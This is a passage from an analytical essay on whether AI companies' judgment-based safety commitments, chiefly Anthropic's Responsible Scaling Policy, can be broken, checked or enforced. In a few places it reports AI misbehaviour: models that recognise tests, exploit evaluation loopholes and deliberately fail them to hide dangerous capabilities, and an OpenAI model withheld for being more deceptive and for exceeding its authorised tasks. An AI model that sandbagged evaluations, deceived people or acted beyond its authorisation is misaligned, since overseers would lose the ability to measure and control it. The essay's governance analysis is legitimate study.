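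These cases do not show that safety frameworks are contracts or that a court would enforce them. In *Omnicare*, the court interpreted a statute about selling securities. Mattei and Hopper had exchanged promises, while a company that publishes a framework may receive nothing in return. Anthropic also calls its policy voluntary. But the cases do show how someone can challenge a judgment without proving that it was wrong.

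### Four ways a judgment can be defective

A company would break a promise of the form "if we determine that the model has C, we will apply S" if its executives concluded that a model had C, announced that it did not, and did not apply S. The duty depends on what the company actually concludes, whatever it announces.

But the honesty test does not catch self-deception. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. But an executive who gave in to such pressure might come to believe the convenient answer, and would then pass the test.

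A conclusion can also rest on a stated fact that is false. Suppose a company writes that its model cannot help novices make a pathogen because every novice in its trial failed, when in fact three succeeded. Anyone with the trial records could show that the published reasoning was unsound, without first settling what counts as dangerous. This would not prove that the company had broken its promise, since the executives might have believed the wrong figure.

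If a company skips a procedure it promised to follow, it breaks that promise even if its conclusion is correct. Anthropic would break its promise if its executives approved a Risk Report without the internal criticism it has promised to seek. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, much as investors would have expected Omnicare to look into the law. Skipping a procedure breaks a commitment only if the procedure is compulsory. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, so bypassing the group would not necessarily break OpenAI's framework.

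Finally, a company might reach a conclusion that no reasonable person could have reached on the evidence. This test can identify sincere mistakes and self-deception, but it can't fault a conclusion on which informed people reasonably disagree. Failing it is a breach only if the company promised to judge reasonably, and many judgment clauses contain no such promise. Even without that promise, an absurd conclusion is some evidence of dishonesty, because it is hard to believe that competent executives really held it.

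### A promise with a stated standard

For the external review of "significantly redacted" Risk Reports, Anthropic refers to what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important and to whether readers can still assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make the finding. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic publishes a report on a highly capable model without the results of its main sabotage tests and does not commission a review.

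An insincere finding would be a breach. If the Responsible Scaling Officer admitted in an email that no outsider could judge the report from what was left of it, the email would be strong evidence that Anthropic owed a review, even if the chief executive honestly disagreed. Anthropic might reply that a private remark is not a formal judgment.

A false statement would be less decisive. Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, and it might claim that export-control law required one when it did not. This would discredit the explanation, but the definition depends on how important the missing material is, not on why Anthropic removed it. Skipped procedures would not help much to show a breach either, because the policy does not require anyone to ask the four decision-makers the question or record their answers.

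Much more evidence is available for the reasonableness test. Someone could show the full and public versions of the report to ten researchers who have no ties to Anthropic. If nine of them said that the missing results were important and that they could not assess the conclusions without them, a finding that the report was not significantly redacted would be hard to defend. Outsiders could investigate part of the question without the full report, by asking whether readers of the public version can assess its conclusions.

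Whether an honest but unreasonable finding would break the promise depends on how one reads the policy. A report counts as significantly redacted "if, in the judgment of" one of the four, it fits the definition. The more natural reading is that one of the four has to find that it fits. But the policy uses "if" rather than "only if", so a critic could argue that any report that fits the definition counts, whatever the four think.

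There is an outside standard on either reading, so the critics are wrong to say there is none. Their claim that the company alone decides is also weaker here, because the trustees can make the finding against the executives' wishes.

### A promise without one

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that "we determine is" significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy does not define "significantly". Suppose Anthropic releases a model without publishing an analysis and says it did not consider the model significantly more capable.

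Outsiders might have some evidence that this was insincere. If Anthropic had told customers that the model was its greatest advance so far, it would have to explain how both statements could be true. It might say that the model had improved mainly at harmless tasks, but the clause refers to capability in general.

Looking for false statements or skipped procedures would probably be less useful here. Anthropic does not have to give reasons for deciding that a model is *not* significantly more capable, so it may not state any facts that can be checked. The procedures for Risk Reports do not expressly apply to this decision, and the clause does not clearly require anyone to consider the question before each release.

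Without a definition, the reasonableness test would be useful only in extreme cases. If the best earlier model scored 60% on a broad set of tests, few people would call a new model significantly more capable if it scored 62%, but almost everyone would if it scored 95%. At 75%, reasonable people could disagree, and the policy would not settle the question. Even at 95%, Anthropic could argue that it had promised only to act on its own honest determination.

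The critics' three premises therefore hold for this clause: the duty begins with a determination, Anthropic alone makes it, and no outside standard sets when it must. But Anthropic could still break its promise by determining that the model was significantly more capable and publishing no analysis, or by lying about what it had determined. That leaves few possible breaches, but in Mattei's case a duty to judge honestly was enough to keep the promise from being illusory.

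A numerical threshold would make it possible to show more breaches. Under another clause, if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a "high" level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others already create, it must discuss its competitors and the benefits of continuing. If it defined "high" as a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1% and published an estimate of 3%, readers could tell that it owed the discussion.

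### Who has the evidence

Someone who wanted to prove any of these defects would need evidence that mostly belongs to the company.

| Defect | Evidence that would show it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not believe its conclusion | Messages, minutes, testimony | Executives and their colleagues |
| A stated fact is false | Test results and trial records | The company's testers, and outside evaluators for tests they ran |
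| The company skipped a promised step | Drafts and approval records | Staff, though anyone can check a publication date |
| No reasonable person could have reached the conclusion | Everything the company knew at the time | The company, and anyone who has read the unredacted report |

In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it is "no small task for an investor" to identify the facts that make an opinion misleading. But an investor whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can then demand the company's documents through the lawsuit. A researcher who suspects that an AI company has misjudged a model generally has no such lawsuit, unless a law such as California's SB 53 leads to one.

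Judgment clauses are therefore usually opaque rather than empty, in the terms used earlier. Contrary to what the critics say, a company can break such a commitment, but they are right that outsiders will seldom be able to prove it has.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to show that a commitment has been broken. Those at Anthropic who receive the full Risk Reports can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. The company promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. But permission to criticise the company may not include permission to publish its confidential test results, so an employee who says a determination was wrong might not be free to publish the evidence.

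Outsiders can also look for a pattern across many determinations. Suppose that an unbiased assessor would decide half of all borderline cases against the company. The chance of that assessor deciding ten such cases in a row in the company's favour would be about one in a thousand. If the company did so, outsiders would have evidence of bias, but they could not tell which of the ten decisions was wrong, or whether the executives were lying or deceiving themselves. They would also have to know that the cases were borderline, which they could learn only if the company published how close each model had come to the threshold.

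## Is discretion unavoidable while tests of AI systems are immature?

Companies could avoid much of this difficulty by promising a safeguard at a stated test score, as in form A. Their main defence for not doing so is that nobody yet knows which test or score to use. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, without specifying how to make it.

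If Anthropic is right, a company that wrote a precise threshold into its policy today would probably choose a bad one, and would have to rewrite the policy whenever a test proved misleading. On this view, the most a careful company can promise is to use its judgment.

### Why "significant" has no number

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks compares the thresholds of six member companies and finds that they all use roughly the same criterion, which is whether the model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Each company describes the necessary amount of help with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concludes that developers still have to judge how much help is too much.

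Companies also have to decide what to compare the model with. Some use the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2023, and others use whatever is available now. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2023 tools, 12% with today's tools, and 15% with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2023 tools, but adds only three percentage points compared with today's. According to the Forum, using a fixed year stops a series of small increases from hiding a large total increase, but may become too inflexible as the world changes.

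The Forum also thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends looking at several abilities together, including planning an experiment, acquiring equipment and correcting a failed protocol, but says it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

The Forum represents companies that benefit from discretion, so it has some reason to find discretion necessary. But it admits that subjective thresholds make companies hard to compare, and suggests that the companies try to agree on what "significant" means.

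### Tests that stop working

Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. It could not clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 while saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it.

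Other companies had the same experience. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Tests become inconclusive partly because they saturate. Once every new model scores near the top, a test can no longer separate a dangerous model from one that is merely good at tests. Evaluators then have to build harder tests, which take longer to run and are often harder to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

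METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

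Such tasks make it harder to write a threshold that doesn't depend on judgment. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a researcher has to decide whether an evaluation is useful. If a company promised to add a safeguard once 30% of a model's evaluation designs were useful, two groups of researchers could still disagree about whether the model had reached 30%.

Measuring the effect of AI on real work has also become more complicated. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. If a programmer supervises four agents for an hour and each finishes one task, the time per task could be an hour or fifteen minutes, depending on how one counts.

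Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This makes low scores in particular less reassuring.

In the invented test from the first section, 90% of dangerous models would pass, compared with 20% of harmless ones. If an observer starts at even odds, the chance that a model with a failing score is dangerous is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. Suppose a third of the dangerous models that would have passed recognise the test and deliberately fail it. Only 60% of dangerous models then pass, and that chance rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. A company that had promised to rely on the score would be wrong three times as often when it released a model that failed the test.

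### The cost of writing a rule too early

Lawyers have long debated whether to fix the content of a law in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a standard against driving at an "excessive" speed. Somebody has to work out the right limit before the rule takes effect. Under the standard, a court can wait until a case arises, but then it has to work out what counts as excessive in every case, and drivers have to guess what it will decide.

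Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often the law will be used. Suppose a rule takes 100 days of work to write and one day to apply to each model, while a standard takes 10 days to write and six days to apply. Beyond 18 models, the rule takes less work in total. If tests change so quickly that the rule is obsolete after six models, it will have taken 106 days, and the standard only 46.

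AI companies release few models, each model differs from the last, and tests quickly become outdated. Kaplow's analysis therefore seems to support the companies' preference for standards over rules, at least for now.

But in Kaplow's example, a court applies the standard against excessive speed. Under a judgment clause, the company applies the standard to itself, as if the driver decided whether the speed was excessive. A company that adopts a standard avoids the work of writing a good rule, and it also avoids much of the later work of applying the standard if nobody outside examines how it did so. Kaplow's trade-off can justify deciding later, but it is not a reason to let the person whose conduct is in question make the decision.

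### A proposed number, and how it could mislead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

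OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. The chief scientist proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

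Using one fixed measure has already been informative. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This also shows how hard it is to set a limit in advance. If OpenAI had set a limit 0.05 below its current loss, reaching it would have taken more than two years at the old pace but about four months at the new one.

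Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The figures below compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. They are taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

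| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed to add extra safeguards whenever the loss fell below 0.89, they would have had to add them for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Form A produced the same kind of error in the first section's table.

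Kaplan also warned that a company could shift the number through the way it sets up training or formats the evaluation. To stay clear of the limit, the company would need its model to look worse at predicting text, which is presumably easier to arrange than the better score needed to cheat on most tests. His third objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this might be the more dangerous path.

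Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the related problem that a model's average loss per token depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 270 for each. If one model divides the document into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses are 0.90 and 1.08. He noted a concern that the way OpenAI's models divide text changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that its graph might not correct for this. He still considered the measure useful and urged other companies to publish theirs, since even figures that can't be compared between companies show how fast each company is progressing.

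Outsiders would also have trouble checking the limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so only the companies can run the tests, and Kaplan's and Pachocki's numbers are on different scales. Pachocki's proposal would make the condition for a safeguard much more precise. But someone would still have to confirm the score and decide whether the company's monitoring had reached the milestone that allowed it to continue.

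The exchange supports one part of the companies' defence, that a single number is a poor substitute for judgment about what a model can do. But Kaplan proposed combining several measurements, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

### What immature tests do not excuse

Anthropic's statement is about what it can specify in a policy that has to cover models it hasn't built yet. It will know far more a month before it tests a particular model, including which tests it will run and how earlier models did on them. It could then write down which results would change its mind, as Popper asked of scientists, even if it would choose different tests for the next model. This is harder while the field is immature, but still possible.

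Bad tests also don't explain every vague passage in the frameworks, since a company could score 54% in SaferAI's ratings just by copying the best existing practice.

The case for making the company the only judge is even weaker. If informed people can read the same evidence differently, the public has more reason to want a second opinion, especially when the company giving the first one profits from the release. Anthropic seems to agree. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and writes that ideally third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

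A defender could reply that no suitable third party exists yet. Anthropic points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its Risk Reports, and describes its external reviews as an experiment. Outsiders might also understand a new model less well than the people who trained it. This is a good reason for the company to make the first decision, and perhaps to keep the final one for a while, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from outsiders. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

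When a company withholds its reasons, it usually cites something other than the immaturity of its tests. Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it concerns competitors rather than the quality of the tests.

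The assessment also supports part of the defence. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about what it meant. Better access therefore did not remove the need for judgment. But a company that relies more on judgment needs to show readers more of its reasoning, because a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how uncertain it was, or which interpretation the company preferred and why.

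### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A company also has to decide what to do before it has reached a conclusion. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had an answer. It required the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. This amounts to a fourth way of writing the promise:

- Form D: unless we determine that the model lacks C, we will apply S.

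Form D relies on the company's judgment as much as form C does. The difference is in what happens when the company is unsure.

| What the company has concluded | Form C | Form D |
|---|---|---|
| The model has C | Safeguard required | Safeguard required |
| The model lacks C | Not required | Not required |
| Nothing yet | Not required | Safeguard required |

Suppose a company says it has "determined" something only when it is at least 90% sure. In the first section, a score of 62% left the chance that the model was dangerous at 82% if the test was good and 56% if it was poor. Neither figure reaches 90%, so form C would not require the filter in either case. Form D would require it in both, because the company would be at most 44% sure that the model is harmless. The company and its critics would not need to agree on the quality of the test to agree on whether each form requires the filter.

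Anthropic described its decision on Opus 4 as proactive and said the policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. But by its own account of the policy, it seems to have had little choice. It had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the safeguards applied by default. It could remove them later if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

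Form D would also make some breaches easier to show. A company would break its promise if it released a model without the safeguard and had never determined that the model lacked the capability. To defend itself, it would need to produce a determination, and if it had to publish its determinations, anyone could check whether one existed. A dishonest or careless company could still determine that a dangerous model was harmless, but it would then be committed to a claim that later tests or incidents might contradict.

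Immature tests are a better argument for form D than for form C. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about the first version of Anthropic's policy in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024). Kasirzadeh pointed out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, cannot cover every way of misusing a model. Until evaluations improve, Kasirzadeh suggested, companies might put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a high-risk system. They would treat models as dangerous at a lower estimated risk, test for longer, and release in stages. Kasirzadeh also wanted developers to be accountable in particular for dangerous models they had classified as safe.

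The main objection to form D is that a company would have to restrict some harmless models, because it would need to be 90% sure a model was harmless before leaving it unrestricted. Even a model that failed the invented test would be restricted, since it would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous. Such restrictions can be burdensome. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 filters might occasionally block legitimate questions, and its security measures included more than 100 separate controls.

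Whether this cost is worth accepting depends on the safeguard. If a needless filter costs *c* and a missing one would lead to an expected loss of *L* when the model is dangerous, the filter is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds *c*/*L*. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, that threshold is 0.1%. Halting development would cost the company much more, and Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone could leave the world less safe. One can accept that argument about a pause and still think that a filter should be the default.

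Early preparation can also reduce the burden of acting under uncertainty. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards before any of its models needed them, because it expected that a coming model might. When Opus 4 proved hard to classify, Anthropic could release it with the protections already in place. A company that had waited for a firm conclusion would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without safeguards.

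Anthropic's current policy combines both forms. The company promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons, so it no longer has to decide whether each new model needs them. It also recommends to the industry that once it is "plausible" that a developer's systems could commit dangerous sabotage, the developer should argue that they will not. But the threshold for automated AI research, one of the capabilities METR finds increasingly hard to measure, is met only "if we determine" that it is, so it remains unmet while the company is unsure.

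### Decisions that cost the company something

Defenders can also cite cases where companies used their discretion against their own commercial interest. Anthropic accepted the expense of ASL-3 though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was dangerous. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 while it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Altman and Brockman later wrote that a September pause in training and evaluating the company's top models came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief.

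The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

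These decisions are evidence against the view that a company will always find a way to declare its model safe. If OpenAI had wanted only to release GPT-6.1 Astra on time, it could presumably have called the results inconclusive or the risk acceptable. Instead, its staff applied a standard that the company could have interpreted more leniently, and its leadership accepted a delay.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by holding the model back. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have made the same decision. A model that customers were eager to use but that mainly endangered other people would be a better test of OpenAI's restraint. The Astra pause is closer to that test, since many buyers value strong cyber capabilities.

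Outsiders also hear about cautious decisions more reliably than about careless ones. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, and a cancelled release is difficult to hide. If the company talks itself into releasing a model it should have held back, the public sees an ordinary product launch.

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October after deciding that the alignment results were good enough, users might eventually have noticed the deception. But OpenAI could have withheld the evidence that it had ignored its own standard.

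## Have precisely worded commitments held companies to more?

Critics of judgment clauses often assume that more exact promises would make a company easier to hold accountable. The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a partial test of that assumption, because the first version, published in September 2023, contained far more dates and numbers than the current one.

### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

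In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic set a threshold score for one danger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model that succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks would need the next level of safeguards, which is a promise of form A.

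Anthropic also wanted its tests to give early warning, triggering while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Suppose that a test triggers at 100 units of effective compute and that models become dangerous at 600. A model at 99 units would not trigger the test, but it would be tested again after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and would trigger it then, before becoming dangerous. Without the margin, the company could train a dangerous model between two tests.

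Even in this version, Anthropic could explain away a high score, as it can under form C. If a test was triggered, the company would pause training, and it could then decide that the test had been "overly conservative". But it had to write new tests and update its public policy before it resumed, so the explanation would have left a public trace.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements.

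| What the policy required | What Anthropic reported | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | It finished its latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | It used other tasks without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required | Stopped fixing its tests in the policy |
| Tests that draw out close to the best a model can do | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
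| A sixfold safety margin | It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin | Dropped the number |

People could see that Anthropic was three days late without deciding whether a model was dangerous, so the critics are right about precise wording on this point. But outsiders learned of the delay only because Anthropic reported it, and it was probably the least important of the four cases. The missing margin mattered more because the margin made it safe to keep training between tests. Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict the margin with confidence, which suggests that it had promised a number it did not know how to measure.

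Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. It defended the longer testing interval by saying that the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That may well be true, but the longer interval also meant that a similar delay in future would not count as a breach.

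### From test scores to arguments

Version 2.0 took effect the same month. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called it a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The company no longer committed to particular tests. Its staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the thresholds now described capabilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The old autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint", and reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

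Anthropic argued in the policy's changelog that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had also concluded that the autonomous abilities described in the first policy did not call for stronger safeguards after all.

SaferAI, which later scored twelve companies' frameworks, called the update a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, and it lowered the company's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

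Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about the same change under the post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. One complained that the conditions in Anthropic's promises had depended on test results and now depended on the personal judgment of two executives, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only veto a staff finding that a model was below a threshold. The critic withdrew part of the complaint, but still thought a 50% score was more objective than "some opaque internal process" and suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along.

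If that suspicion is right, the numbers in version 1.0 gave outsiders a false picture of how Anthropic made its decisions, and removing them changed less than SaferAI feared. Version 2.0 was also stricter in one way, because it made stronger safeguards the default in cases of doubt (form D). That default is why Claude Opus 4 received the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Under a fixed score, Anthropic might have released the model without them.

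### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4. Version 1.0 had committed the company to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before it trained any model that needed ASL-3, so that it would always know which results should make it stop again. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on March 31, 2025, explaining in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

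On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 without having kept its 2023 promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold, and Obsolete found none in the current policy.

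Anthropic had not broken this promise under the policy in force that May, because that policy no longer included it. Under the 2023 text, the company would have had a lot to explain. A journalist could make the comparison only because the original wording was so specific, which would not have been possible if Anthropic had merely promised to think ahead about more dangerous models.

But readers could easily have missed that the promise had gone. The policy's changelog recorded the removal, while Anthropic's website summary of the same revision mentioned only the new commitment. Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks suggests that such omissions are common, since companies' own accounts left out many material changes.

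On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to make a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) hard to steal. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

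Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from a model at this level was large numbers of people using it without safeguards, and that jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, were more likely to cause this than theft. The company added that relatively few employees would be able to steal the weights, but it did not say how many. A criminal who took over one of those employees' accounts might also gain the same access.

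The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had been about to fail its own standard. The standard applied as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before May 14, and its security met only the narrower version, it would have been in breach until the wording changed, unless it used the temporary measures that the policy allowed. If it reached that point later, or if its security also met the wider version, there was no breach. Outsiders could see both texts and both dates, but they could not inspect the company's security.

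The standard took up more than a page and listed the attackers it covered, but Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy at Anthropic at the time, later wrote that the company's staff had disagreed about what it required. Some thought it was supposed to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the aim was lower.

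### Deadlines at xAI and Google

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft of its safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without one, and the Midas Project pointed this out within days. xAI gave no public explanation and published its finished framework on August 20. Because the promise had a date, anyone could see from xAI's website that the company had missed it, but xAI suffered little beyond some critical press coverage.

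Google's case was harder to settle. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for significant new public releases. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without such a report. Obsolete noted that Google took weeks to publish one, and that the first version, in April, had little detail. Google responded that the March release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation once the model was generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments.

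Nobody disputed the dates, only whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a public release. Google's promise contained no judgment clause, but the company could still defend itself with its own reading of an ordinary word. It could not have used this defence if it had promised a report by the day any member of the public could use a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the publicly disclosed behaviour of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

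The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well but secretly would also have scored zero. They recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet each commitment. The scores also can't isolate the effect of precise wording, because some of the promises are more expensive or more sensitive than others. For example, a company can describe a new model's safety tests more freely than its defences against theft.

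### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic made its largest change to the policy on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. It had previously described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, which version 1.0 had promised explicitly. Version 3.0 removed that language. It also moved the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

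The old promise had always included an exception, which grew over time. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. By version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

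In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not keep up. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with a lower level and will raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's official reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons more specific to precise promises. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the necessary security by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done little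 to benefit the public. That is why he had felt pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert the world to danger. He described a grey zone in which a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low, but cannot convince others that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic gave Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had run a large randomised trial. He thought a company that paused at that stage would look alarmist.

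A costly trigger can distort a judgment. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly calling a model harmless would cost a company $50 million in lost reputation. If admitting the danger means adding a $5 million filter, honesty is cheaper than the error, but if it means a $5 billion pause, honesty costs 100 times as much. Williams and Freund report this incentive as part of the case for the rewrite. They add that if Anthropic had kept its promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

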